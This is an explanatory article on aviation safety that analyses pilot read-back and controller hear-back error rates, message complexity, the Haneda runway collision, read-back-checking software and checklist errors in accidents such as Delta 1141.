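International rules require pilots to always repeat certain items. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* lists route clearances and any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, cross, hold short of or taxi back along a runway. It also lists the runway in use, altitudes, headings, speeds, altimeter settings (the air pressure a pilot dials in to make the altimeter read correctly) and the codes that identify aircraft on radar. The list doesn't include radio frequencies, although pilots often get those wrong.

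"Roger" is not enough for these items because, like a microphone click, it is the same whether the pilot heard 340 or 310. Cardosi (1994) points out in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* that it deprives the controller of the chance to catch an error, but accepts that pilots often need the short reply when a frequency is extremely busy. In the paper's US tower recordings, pilots gave a full read-back of 28 percent of messages and a partial one of 37 percent. They answered 27 percent with a bare acknowledgement and another 7 percent by clicking the microphone button.

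### What the tape studies counted

Cardosi's study for the US Department of Transportation covered about 48 hours of tape from ten airport control towers, half from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. The analysts counted an error when a pilot repeated something different from what the controller had said. They found 19 errors in 8,444 messages, which is 0.23 percent, or one every two and a half hours. Pilots read back only about 65 percent of the messages, so about 0.35 percent of read-backs contained an error. Cardosi had also found a rate below 1 percent in a 1993 study of en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, and Morrow, Lee and Rodvold had found a rate below 1 percent in approach control.

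Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, found a much higher error rate. They analysed 52 hours of recordings made at peak times between October 2003 and February 2004 at five of the busiest approach-control facilities in the United States. Of 11,159 read-backs, 688 (6.2 percent) contained at least one error.

Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as an error. They compared each read-back with the standard wording in the Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for controllers. A pilot told to "turn left heading two one zero" who answered only "two one zero" made an error, because he left out the words that explain the number. Omissions of words or digits made up 64 percent of the errors. When the researchers accepted partly repeated numbers and some missing words, the error rate fell to 1.3 percent.

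Changing the total we divide by affects the error rate much less. Dividing the 723 separate errors by the 14,546 headings, speeds and other items that pilots read back gives a rate of 5.0 percent.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), a later study by the same team, examined en route control using 51 hours of recordings from five centres in 2006. This time the team counted omissions separately from content that pilots had changed or put in the wrong order. Koenig describes an even stricter count, in which FAA researchers marked every departure from standard phraseology. A controller who said "say your speed" instead of "say airspeed" was counted as making two errors, adding "your" and replacing "airspeed" with "speed".

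| Recordings | Hours | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten towers (Cardosi) | 48 | Content different from the controller's | 0.23% of messages |
| Five approach facilities (Prinzo and colleagues), lenient count | 52 | As below, but forgiving partial numbers and some missing words | 1.3% of read-backs |
| The same, strict count | 52 | Changed, reordered or missing content | 6.2% of read-backs |
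| Five en route centres (Prinzo and colleagues), without omissions | 51 | Changed or reordered content | 4.0% of read-backs |
| The same, with omissions | 51 | Any missing word or digit as well | 71% of read-backs |
| Three approach facilities (Koenig) | 9 | Any departure from standard phraseology | 59% of units of pilots' speech |

Nearly all the en route omissions left out only a word such as "point" in a radio frequency or "thousand" in an altitude, so the 71 percent is less alarming than it sounds. Some of the errors in the approach recordings may not have been real read-back mistakes. The beginning was cut off in 207 read-backs, as in "thirty heading", perhaps only because the pilot pressed the microphone button late.

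Definitions don't explain the whole gap, however. Even with omissions excluded, the en route error rate was 4.0 percent in 2006, compared with less than 1 percent in 1993. Pilots may have become less accurate, but the earlier analysts may also have been more lenient. Prinzo and colleagues note that a 1996 approach-control study by Cardosi and others did not describe its criteria for judging read-backs. Errors in which pilots read back wrong content ranged from one every two and a half hours on a tower frequency to about three an hour on an en route frequency.

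These rates also depend on how often pilots read messages back. In approach control, full read-backs rose from 60 percent of messages in the 1996 study to 83 percent in 2003–04. A pilot who mishears an altitude adds to the error count only by repeating it, not by saying "roger". Better compliance can therefore raise the measured rate even if pilots mishear no more often. In the terms of the earlier model, the tapes measure e × s, the errors that show, but not e by itself.

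The recordings also contain read-backs in which the pilot only misspoke. One pilot who had just landed on runway 29 right, and had been told to cross 29 left, read back that he would cross 29 right. Cardosi treated this as a slip of the tongue and left it out. Other wrong read-backs come from pilots who use the comparison effect on purpose. According to Cardosi, some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back what they think they heard and hope that the controller will correct them.

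Software that monitors read-backs could provide much larger counts, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a language model for this job. In two of its examples, the model rejects "right 30" as a read-back of an instruction to turn right to heading 330, but accepts a read-back that is worded differently from the controller's instruction and has the correct flight number, altitude, approach and runway. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) similarly accepts a read-back that begins with "ehm" and treats "two-fifty" as shorthand for 250 knots, though the FAA analysis that Koenig describes would have marked both as errors.

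Sending observers is a simpler way to get comparable counts. A 2025 Asia-Pacific paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, includes a form for observers to record whether the pilot read back each clearance, any discrepancy, and how the controller responded to it.

### Message length and memory

Longer messages produced more faulty read-backs in the approach recordings. When the controller's message had one topic, such as a heading or a speed, 3.8 percent of read-backs were faulty. The rate was 6.1 percent with two topics, 8.5 percent with three and 25.7 percent with four. Messages with four topics made up 5 percent of the total but accounted for 22 percent of the faulty read-backs. Similarly, in Cardosi's 1993 en route study, the 4 percent of messages with five or more pieces of information accounted for 26 percent of the errors.

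Faulty read-backs are bound to become more common as topics are added, because each topic is another chance to make an error. If every topic carried the same independent risk of 3.8 percent, read-backs would be faulty 7.5 percent of the time with two topics, 11.1 percent with three and 14.5 percent with four. The measured rates for two and three topics are lower than these, so combining two or three topics seems to have done no harm. With four topics, the measured rate is well above the 14.5 percent that the extra chances alone would produce.

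Prinzo and colleagues explain the effect through verbal working memory. People keep spoken words in mind by silently repeating them, and the average adult can hold about seven words or digits this way. Without repetition, the words begin to fade after about two seconds, and new words can displace them. A pilot listening to the fourth item therefore has trouble rehearsing the first.

One clearance in the approach recordings shows how quickly a message can exceed that. The controller told the crew to turn left to heading 300, to maintain 3,500 feet until a point named ANVAL, to make an instrument approach to runway 27 left, and to fly at 180 knots. Controllers say most numbers digit by digit, so the crew had to hold ten digits as well as a place name and two "lefts". Splitting the message in two reduces the load:

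| Transmission | Content | Digits to hold |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Heading 300; 3,500 feet until ANVAL; approach to runway 27 left; 180 knots | 10 |
| First of two | Heading 300; 180 knots | 6 |
| Second of two | 3,500 feet until ANVAL; approach to runway 27 left | 4 |

The crew reads back the heading and speed before hearing the rest, so it never has to remember more than six digits at once. At the average rates above, a four-topic message has a 25.7 percent chance of a faulty read-back. Splitting it into two messages of two topics each lowers the chance of at least one faulty read-back to 11.9 percent. With four single-topic messages, the chance is slightly higher than with two, at 14.5 percent, and the exchange takes more radio time. Controllers often combine instructions because they are short of time, and even one extra exchange uses some of it.

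The crew read all four items back correctly, but in a different order. An experienced pilot probably hears "one eight zero" as one familiar speed instead of three separate digits. Airline pilots also often set the new values on their controls while the controller is still talking, and private pilots sometimes write them down.

The calculation probably overstates what splitting messages would achieve, because long approach messages tend to contain the hardest items. Pilots made errors in 18.6 percent of altitude restrictions, which tie an altitude to a place or condition, as in "until ANVAL". They made errors in 10.6 percent of speeds and 1.2 percent of plain altitudes. An altitude restriction may be hard even when the controller sends it alone, and the recordings don't show how much of the error rate comes from that difficulty and how much from message length.

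Familiarity can matter more than length. Prinzo and colleagues cite an experiment by Rantanen and Kokayeff in which airline pilots copied down recorded clearances. The pilots copied neither element of one two-element clearance correctly, but reproduced 92 percent of another with eight elements. Length also had little effect in Cardosi's tower recordings, where pilots made no errors in reading back the longest messages. Cardosi suggests that pilots near an airport often know roughly what the controller will tell them, from standard procedures, recorded airport information and instructions to other aircraft. But the study found only 19 errors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of length.

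In the en route recordings, pilots omitted, changed or reordered more of the content when messages were longer. Prinzo and colleagues recommend limiting each message to three topics and sending route clearances separately. One route clearance in their recordings listed a long series of latitudes and longitudes across the ocean, followed by an altitude and a speed. They also recommend that controllers repeat place names, and spell them if necessary, because about two-thirds of pilots' requests for repetition or confirmation followed messages that named a location or control facility.

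### Similar numbers, frequency changes and language

Pilots can also mix up numbers when a message contains several. A tower controller told a pilot to turn right to heading 135 and cleared him for takeoff on runway 12. The pilot read back "heading one two zero", apparently turning the runway number into a heading. Cardosi thinks the unusual order, with the heading before the runway, may have contributed. In 56 of the 723 errors in the approach recordings, pilots replaced one kind of information with another.

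Changes of radio frequency accounted for 49 of the 162 en route errors, more than any other source, partly because controllers give so many of them. Pilots made errors in 4.2 percent of frequency read-backs, a lower rate than for altimeter settings (6.1 percent) or altitude restrictions (5.8 percent). A pilot who dials in the wrong frequency usually comes back to ask for it again, which takes up the controller's time when he expected to be finished with that aircraft.

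Familiarity helps only when the message is the expected one. In an example from Cardosi, a controller told a pilot to change runway and land on 16 left. The controller paused before the change but did not stress it. The pilot read back the rest of the instruction correctly, then said "cleared to land one six right", the runway he had been expecting.

Evidence on speech rate is weaker. Cardosi's analysts looked for factors that might have contributed to the 19 read-back errors and 78 requests for repetition, and did not link any of them to fast speech or accent. Cardosi warns that the sample was too small to prove that these don't matter. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a later study from the same research centre, the Volpe Center, advises controllers to speak slowly, especially when they are under pressure and have no time to repeat themselves.

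ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) also recommends slow, clear transmissions, because one of the speakers is often not using their first language. Prinzo and colleagues heard foreign crews read back a speed of 200 knots as "two zero hundred", and answer an instruction to keep other traffic in sight with "maintain visual approach", which refers to a way of landing. About one in six aircraft in their en route recordings had a foreign registration, but the error rates combine all crews, so they don't show how much language contributed.

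The Volpe Center suggests that controllers pause briefly between words for foreign pilots, who may find it hard to hear where one word ends and the next begins. It also warns that repeating "one seven" as "seventeen" to make the number clearer can confuse pilots whose own language groups numbers differently. German, for example, puts the five before the twenty in 25.

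## Missed read-back errors, and correct read-backs followed by wrong actions

In American recordings from the 1990s, controllers corrected about two-thirds of pilots' wrong read-backs on average. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) give the rate for four types of control in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*. Prinzo and colleagues found a far lower rate in their approach recordings from 2003–04.

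| Recordings | Wrong read-backs that controllers corrected |
|---|---|
| En route control, 1990s | 89% |
| Tower control of runways, 1990s | 63% |
| Approach control, 1990s | 60% |
| Tower control of taxiing aircraft, 1990s | 50% |
| Approach control, 2003–04 | 8% |

The 1990s rates come from very few errors. The study of runway traffic found only 19, of which controllers corrected 12 (63 percent). With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The higher en route rate may reflect a real difference. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers miss more errors when they are busy, but the tapes don't show what controllers were doing when they missed one.

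### Where the 92 percent figure comes from

The 8 percent in the last row is the source of the claim that controllers miss 92 percent of read-back errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) credits the figure to the 2009 report on en route control by Prinzo's team, but it comes from the team's 2006 report on approach control, in which controllers left 665 of 723 errors uncorrected. Most of those errors were missing words, digits or place names, which controllers almost never corrected.

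| Error in the read-back, approach control 2003–04 | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 461 | 8 (2%) |
| Wrong number | 128 | 38 (30%) |
| Other wrong content | 115 | 8 (7%) |
| Changed order | 19 | 4 (21%) |

A pilot who answers "seventy knots" when told to fly at 170 makes an error by this count. But an airliner can't fly that slowly, and the controller can follow its progress on radar. According to Prinzo and colleagues, researchers who sit with controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after some faulty read-backs. The 8 percent is therefore a rate of corrections, and controllers probably noticed more errors than they corrected.

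Controllers also let about 70 percent of the wrong numbers pass, so missing words don't explain everything. They corrected 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies, 6 of 32 wrong headings and 4 of 13 wrong altitudes. By the team's more lenient count, about 145 read-backs were still faulty. Even if all 58 corrections were of those read-backs, controllers corrected only 40 percent of them, compared with 60 percent in the 1990s. One possible reason for the drop is that the later recordings all came from periods of heavy traffic, while the earlier ones included periods of moderate traffic.

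### How many errors get through

The tower recordings supply rough values for e × (1 − s × h). About 0.35 percent of read-backs contained an error. If pilots misheard just as often when they gave no read-back, e is 0.35 per 100 messages. Pilots read back 65 percent of messages in full or in part, so s is about 0.65, and h is 0.63. The rate at which errors get through is then

0.35 × (1 − 0.65 × 0.63) ≈ 0.21 per 100 messages,

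or about one message in 480. If pilots read back everything, the rate would fall to 0.13 per 100. If controllers instead corrected every wrong read-back, but pilots read back no more than before, it would fall to 0.12. Missing read-backs and missed corrections therefore do about equal harm in this example. The true s is probably lower than 0.65, because a partial read-back can leave out the very item the pilot misheard.

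Very few of these errors lead to an incident. Van Es (2004), in *Air-ground Communication Safety Study*, used a sample of 444 incidents relevant to European aviation to estimate that there are 2.4 communication incidents of all kinds per million instructions. Chen and colleagues estimated one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation, for every 163,000 hearback errors.

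That second estimate probably understates the risk of each error. Chen and colleagues assumed that about 500 American towers each have two frequencies, with one read-back error an hour on each, day and night. Cardosi's tower recordings contained only one every two and a half hours. If errors are rarer than Chen and colleagues assumed, each one carries a higher risk.

### What pilots and controllers reported

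Tapes of what people said seldom show why they made mistakes, so Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports that pilots and controllers sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between July 1991 and May 1996. The reports described 407 communication errors. Van Es used similar categories for the European study, which covers January 2002 to August 2003 and includes equipment failures.

| Type of problem | US reports | European study |
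|---|---|---|
| Wrong read-back that the controller did not correct | 47% | 31% |
| No read-back | 25% | 3% |
| Controller missed their own error in a correct read-back | 18% | 5% |
| Lost contact or equipment failure | Excluded | 38% |
| Other | 10% | 24% |

In the third type, the pilot repeats exactly what the controller said, but the controller had meant to say something else. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50, and another ordered a right turn instead of a left. Neither controller noticed the mistake when the pilot correctly read the instruction back. Cardosi and colleagues call this a "hearback type II" error. They also include a few cases in which a pilot announced a plan that should have alarmed the controller.

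A correct read-back gives the controller a second chance to notice such a slip, but only if he compares it with what he intended rather than with his memory of what he said, which it will match. Cardosi and colleagues recommend checking it against the flight strip, where the controller notes a flight's details and clearances. This should catch many slips of the tongue, though one controller in the reports had also entered the wrong altitude in the aircraft's label on the radar display.

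Similar call signs, the names that identify flights on the radio, were the most common cause in the US reports, appearing in 15 percent of them. Pilots' expectations appeared in 13 percent and controllers' workload in 11 percent. In the European study, similar call signs contributed to 20 percent of incidents.

When two flights have similar call signs, the wrong pilot may accept a clearance and read back everything correctly except the call sign. Cardosi and colleagues advise pilots in that situation to give their call sign at both the beginning and the end of the read-back. Even so, the controller may not hear the mistake, because the two pilots may answer at once and block each other's transmissions.

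The reports are a poor guide to how often each error happens. People write them voluntarily, usually after an error has had consequences, and most describe only one side of the exchange. For example, 47 percent of the reports of a controller missing a wrong read-back involved altitudes, although the tapes showed that pilots seldom read altitudes back incorrectly. A wrong altitude can bring two aircraft too close together, so people are more likely to report it.

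### Why controllers miss wrong read-backs

At the error rate in the tower recordings, a controller hears about 285 correct read-backs for every wrong one. He has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may hear it as correct even when it is wrong. Cardosi and colleagues consider this expectation perhaps the most fundamental cause of hearback errors, and suspect that people leave it out of their reports because it seems too obvious.

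An Australian incident that van Es describes shows how a listener can fill in the expected word. A controller in Darwin approved a cruising level of 35,000 feet for a Boeing 737 and passed this on to controllers in Brisbane, who understood 39,000 and read back "three niner zero". The signal was briefly unclear at "niner", and the Darwin controller heard "five". Another 737 was flying the opposite route at 35,000 feet. The crew of one aircraft eventually became aware of the other and took avoiding action.

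While a pilot is speaking, the controller may also be planning the next transmission or working out how to keep two aircraft apart. One controller missed a wrong read-back while he was briefing the colleague about to relieve him and a supervisor was telling him about another change.

A higher workload may cause more errors as well as make them harder to catch. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, a controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5 percent of the clearances led to a read-back error or a request to repeat, compared with 12 percent at 210 words a minute. If controllers talk faster when they are busy, a higher workload raises e as well as lowering h.

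Catching one error can distract a controller from another. In one US report, a controller and a trainee told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn when passing 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 and 2,000. The controller and trainee noticed only the wrong altitude for the turn. In a European incident, a controller cleared an aircraft to descend to 15,000 feet, and the pilot read back 18,000. The controller challenged this but then said 13,000 by mistake. The pilot read that back correctly, and the controller let it pass.

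A correction may also fail the first time. Chen and colleagues quote an exchange at New York's John F. Kennedy airport in which a controller told a pilot to cross runway 31 left, and the pilot read back 13 left. The controller repeated the whole instruction, and the pilot again said 13 left. He got it right only after the controller singled out the runway and said it twice.

Cardosi and colleagues think it is futile to tell controllers to guard against distraction, because their job requires them to plan one action while carrying out another. Comparing the read-back with the flight strip is more practical because it gives controllers something specific to do. But it takes a moment of attention, which a controller may not have when errors are most likely.

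Several listeners may still miss a wrong read-back. Van Es describes a crew that had landed on runway 16 right in low visibility. The controller told them to stop before the parallel runway, 16 left, but the first officer read back the usual clearance to cross it. The captain had missed the instruction because a cockpit warning was sounding, and he took the controller's silence as confirmation. In the tower, a call on a loudspeaker drowned out the read-back, so both the controller and the supervisor missed it. The pilots of an aircraft taking off on 16 left also missed it because they were setting the engines. Their aircraft cleared the tail of the crossing aircraft by less than 100 feet.

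### When the read-back is right and the action is wrong

In another incident that van Es describes, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to change to frequency 134.77, and the read-back seemed correct. The crew then switched to the wrong frequency and was out of contact for 10 to 15 minutes.

If the crew had understood the instruction, the slip came after the read-back, when someone selected the frequency, so the read-back could not have caught it. A pilot who read the new frequency aloud from the radio before switching to it might have noticed the error.

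A misunderstanding led to a runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda Airport on 2 January 2024. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing on runway 34R collided with a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 at about 17:47. Five of the six people on the Dash 8 died, while all 379 on the Airbus escaped. FlightGlobal reports that the Dash 8 was taking relief supplies to an earthquake area and was due to depart between two arrivals.

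The controller had told the Coast Guard pilot that he was "No. 1". The Express Tribune's *Haneda Airport collision* (2024) explains that this meant he was first in line for takeoff but should wait at a holding point short of the runway. The pilot took it as clearance to enter the runway. His co-pilot also believed they had clearance, according to The Japan Times (2024), so neither pilot could correct the other.

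A pilot who repeats "number one" sounds the same whether he thinks it means first in line or cleared to enter. If he also repeats the holding point, the controller knows that the pilot heard where to go, but not whether he intends to stop there. Saying what he was about to do, such as "entering the runway", would reveal the misunderstanding to a controller who was listening.

The Coast Guard aircraft then stood on the runway for about 40 seconds. Airways reports that an automatic system detected it and displayed a warning, but the controllers did not notice. AVweb's *Human Error Blamed For Fatal Haneda Airport Collision* says the controllers failed to see the aircraft partly because of distractions. The Japan Airlines crew spotted the Coast Guard aircraft only moments before the collision.

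These findings are provisional. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) called for more fact-finding and analysis, and the inquiry was still at the interim stage when the editorial *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* appeared in January 2026.

### Software that checks read-backs

The warning system at Haneda monitored whether an aircraft was on the runway, but software can also compare what the controller and pilot say. Chen and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, designed such a system for control towers. It converts both transmissions to text and uses the call signs to pair each instruction with its reply. It then extracts from each the command and its details, such as "hold short" (stop before) and the name of a runway. If the two don't match, or there is no reply, the system alerts the controller.

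After training on 127 hours of air traffic recordings, the speech recogniser got 15 percent of controllers' words wrong and 32 percent of pilots'. It did better on the parts that matter most, correctly extracting 88 percent of pilots' "hold short" read-backs, but it recognised only 63 percent of the call signs pilots gave.

The system could instead treat the next pilot to speak as the right one, which was correct more than 99 percent of the time, but it would then fail to detect a pilot who accepts another aircraft's clearance.

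The researchers simulated alerts for 220 instructions to hold short of a runway at Kennedy airport. Pilots had read back 199 of them completely. In the other 21, they left out the words "hold short", the runway or both.

| Read-back | Number | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 199 | 18 | 181 |
| Incomplete or missing | 21 | 19 | 2 |

The system detected 90 percent of the faulty read-backs and gave a false alert for 9 percent of the complete ones, so about half of its alerts were false. Some of the correct alerts weren't useful either, because in five of the nine cases where the pilot mentioned neither the instruction nor the runway, the controller had already corrected the omission. Chen and colleagues thought that alerting on about 10 percent of read-backs would be too much for daily work, even with perfect speech recognition.

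False alerts would be a bigger problem if the system checked only for wrong content, which is much rarer than missing content. At the tower error rate of 0.35 percent, 35 of every 10,000 read-backs would be wrong. With the detection and false-alert rates from the simulation, the software would flag about 32 of those and about 900 correct ones, or 28 false alerts for every real one. Controllers would soon expect alerts to be false, just as they now expect read-backs to be correct.

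Better speech recognition would reduce the false alerts, but someone still has to decide which differences should trigger an alert. In 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at Kennedy airport, Chen and colleagues found only three in which the controller insisted on a correction. Controllers routinely accepted items in a different order, missing turn directions, and "see ya" as the reply to a frequency change. The researchers proposed alerting only when a difference is unsafe and falls outside both what controllers tolerate and what pilots customarily say. Retired controllers who advised them liked the idea of delaying the alert so the controller has time to correct the error first.

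In 2017, MITRE planned to build a complete prototype over the following year. Research on the problem continued in 2026 with the language model described in SCOPE. But software that compares only the two transmissions would not flag a correct read-back of a heading the controller gave by mistake, or a pilot who repeats "number one" and then enters the runway.

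## Airline checklists answered by rote

A pilot answering a checklist is meant to check the state of the aircraft himself, whereas in reading back a clearance he repeats what someone has just told him. But the right checklist answer is often the same on every flight, so he can give it without looking.

In a challenge-response checklist, one pilot reads out an item and another checks it and states its condition. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) gives the example of "landing gear". The pilot flying the aircraft looks at three lights, which are green when the wheels are locked down, and answers "down, three green". The pilot who read the item then checks the lights too. Having to answer should make the first pilot look. The second pilot can catch an error only by comparing the answer with the lights, because "down, three green" will match the card even if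 the wheels are not down.

### Setting the controls first and checking them afterwards

In routine flying, pilots usually set the controls from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. They then use a shorter checklist to recheck the most critical items. In an emergency, they more often use a read-do checklist, in which a pilot performs each step as it is read out.

Pilots sometimes skip the flow and use a routine checklist as a read-do list. At one airline that Dismukes and Berman studied, the flow before arrival included turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for signs of failure. The checklist repeated the first two items but not the scan, so a pilot who worked only from the list never did the scan.

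Even for items on the list, a pilot who skips the flow has one chance to get the setting right instead of two. Suppose a pilot who does the flow forgets an item 1 time in 100, and the checklist catches nine out of ten of these omissions. The item is then wrong on 1 flight in 1,000. But if he answers the checklist from his memory of the flow, it catches none of them, because he wrongly remembers setting the item, and the item is wrong on 1 flight in 100. A read-do list avoids this problem, since the pilot knows he hasn't done the step yet.

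### Delta 1141: the right answer with the flaps up

On 31 August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 tried to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps up. Flaps are panels that extend from the wings to add lift at low speed, and this take-off required them at 15 degrees. Twenty-two seconds after leaving the ground, the aircraft hit an antenna beyond the runway, and 14 of the 108 people on board died.

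In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the cockpit recording to reconstruct the crew's actions. The crew had shut down one of the three engines to save fuel in a queue, and postponed part of the taxi checklist until they restarted it. They believed they were fourth in line. Within 15 seconds of beginning the restart, they received permission to taxi onto the runway ahead of the other aircraft, and began to rush the remaining items. The second officer, the third member of the crew, read out "flaps". The first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second.

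He should have based that answer on the flap indicators and on a green light that comes on when the panels on the front of the wings are extended. The indicator needles are horizontal at both 0 and 15 degrees, so he could have misread them at a glance, even though they point in opposite directions. Mistaking an unlit green light for a lit one is harder to explain. The NTSB concluded that he had answered without looking. All three crew members testified that they would have checked the indications by habit, but none could remember doing so on that flight.

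The captain was probably watching where he was taxiing, and the second officer was trying to finish the list. Delta's crews and managers were also unclear about who was supposed to verify the flaps. The answer matched both the checklist and the crew's intention, so nobody could have detected the error by listening. In the earlier model, s was zero despite the specific wording.

As the engines gained power, the second officer saw another clue, a green light that had not come on. The light was for a system that shuts off the air conditioning after an engine failure, and that system arms only when the inner flaps are extended. The system wasn't required for the take-off, so he didn't mention the light to the captain.

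### Skipping a check and reciting it

A year earlier, on 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed while taking off from Detroit. Its flaps were also up, but its crew had not done the taxi checklist at all. A colleague who asks "taxi checklist?" can help a crew that has forgotten it, but the Delta crew had already received that reminder and answered it.

Spanair flight 5022, which crashed at Madrid on 20 August 2008, involved both skipped checks and a check answered by rote. The crew had returned to the ramp with a faulty temperature reading and taxied out again after an hour's delay (Lacagnina, 2012, *Lift Deficit*). Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, found that they did not extend the flaps or cross-check them during the "After Start" checklist, and that they omitted another flap check during the "Taxi" checklist. They did perform the final items before take-off,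 but the commission found that this "was not a real check" of the positions shown on the instruments (findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives).

Conversation may have made it easier for the crew to miss the flaps. CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2022) describes a third person in the cockpit who talked with the crew about the fault while they taxied. The crew were chatting again as they entered the runway, just before the final checklist. The investigators thought that listening to the visitor had reduced the first officer's ability to notice the flap indications.

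COPAC's *Revisión Independiente* (2017), a review on the website of a Spanish pilots' organisation, accuses the CIAIAC inquiry of a lack of rigour, especially in its treatment of flight operations. The crew's reasons for missing the flaps are therefore less certain than the fact that they took off without them.

Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. The count does not separate crews who skipped the checklist item from crews who recited it.

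### Observations from 60 ordinary flights

Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 normal flights at three airlines. He recorded every deviation he saw from the airline's procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

| What the pilots were doing | Deviations | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and each other | 391 | 22 (6%) |
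| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The checklist deviations included both skipping and reciting:

| Checklist deviation | Number |
|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and worked straight from the list | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or that an item was right when it was wrong | 43 |
| Omitted an item, or gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer | 42 |
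| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Did not call for the checklist | 13 |

Crews corrected 10 of the 13 failures to call for a checklist, but only one of the 48 cases in which a pilot skipped the flow. They corrected 17 of the other 133 deviations, which included the 43 faulty answers, so they corrected at most 17 of those answers. A recited answer is harder for the other pilot to notice than a missing checklist, because it sounds like a real answer instead of leaving a silence.

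Like the figures for controllers, the 18 percent includes only what people corrected, not everything they noticed. Many of the deviations were trivial. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences on 31 of the flights and found that 89 percent of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. About 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or configuration. Another observational study they cite found that crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study found that they caught 63 percent, but neither study was likely to count every small deviation.

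Pilots rarely answered without looking. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses. If about half were responses, and the other airlines' lists were similar, the 43 faulty answers were about 1 in 140. The true rate could be higher or lower, because Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. He would have missed a pilot who faced the right panel but looked at the wrong switch, and could have wrongly counted one who checked a switch by moving only their eyes.

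### Why pilots answer without looking

Dismukes and Berman think some pilots answer from the memory of having just set the control. That memory can mislead a pilot who has set the same switch on hundreds of flights, because he or she may confuse this flight with an earlier one. Other pilots may look at the control but see the setting they expect (expectation bias), particularly if they are rushing. Others may respond purely by rote.

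Degani and Wiener's research for *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990) led many airlines to redesign their checklists. They examined how pressure to keep flights moving affects the way pilots use checklists. In a later article, they described pilots who saw a wrongly set item as correct, ran several items together, or left a list unfinished after an interruption.

An interruption can remove the cue that normally prompts an action. Delta's crews could extend the flaps at any time after leaving the ramp area, but the normal procedure in their manual was to wait until all the engines were running. On flight 1141, that left the flaps to be set in the same rushed minute as the engine restart and the delayed checklist. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found 75 memory failures in a sample of 1,299 incident reports, and missing cues were one of their four main themes. They attribute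 such failures to the way memory normally works in well-practised tasks rather than to a lack of expertise.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The Delta recording shows a crew rushing, but in the cockpit observations, the 15 late flights did not have significantly more deviations than the on-time flights. Lateness is a crude measure of time pressure, however, because a punctual crew can still be rushed just before take-off.

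Some crews were consistently less careful than others. Those who made more checklist deviations before take-off tended to make more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). Berman saw at most 2 deviations on 31 of the flights and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. An airline that checks only a few crews could easily miss those who answer by rote.

### Changing the answer, the gesture or the list

A common proposal is for pilots to answer with the value on the instrument instead of "set" or "checked". Dismukes and Berman recommend specifying a response for each component. The 2005 crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 shows why. Its pressurisation system was in manual mode instead of automatic, and the crew missed this in their preparations and on two checklists. The pilots lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

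Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, show how a crew could miss such a setting. In their scenario, a pilot hears "Pressurization?", looks at the landing altitude selector and replies "Set". The selector may be right, but the answer also seems to cover a mode switch that he hasn't looked at. If he had to say "automatic" and then the altitude, he would at least have a reason to look at both.

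A specific answer is not enough, though, as the Delta crew's "fifteen, fifteen, green light" shows. The first officer knew what the flap setting should be and could say the number without looking at the indicators. The second officer told the inquiry that on another flight a first officer had answered 25 degrees, the required setting, when the flaps were at 15.

Stating a value should help most when the pilot can't know it in advance. A fuel gauge gives a different reading on every flight, so a pilot has to look at it to answer correctly. Neither the accident investigations nor the cockpit observations compared crews who state values with crews who say "set", so the size of the benefit is unknown.

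Touching or pointing at the control gives the pilot something to do besides speak. Berman saw a first officer point carefully at each overhead switch as he called it out, which focused both pilots' attention on it. That fits the laboratory finding that pointing draws the gaze, but it is only one observation. A Delta pilot who reached for the flap lever would have found it in the "up" position. But touching the lever doesn't show whether the flaps have moved, so he would still need to read the indicators.

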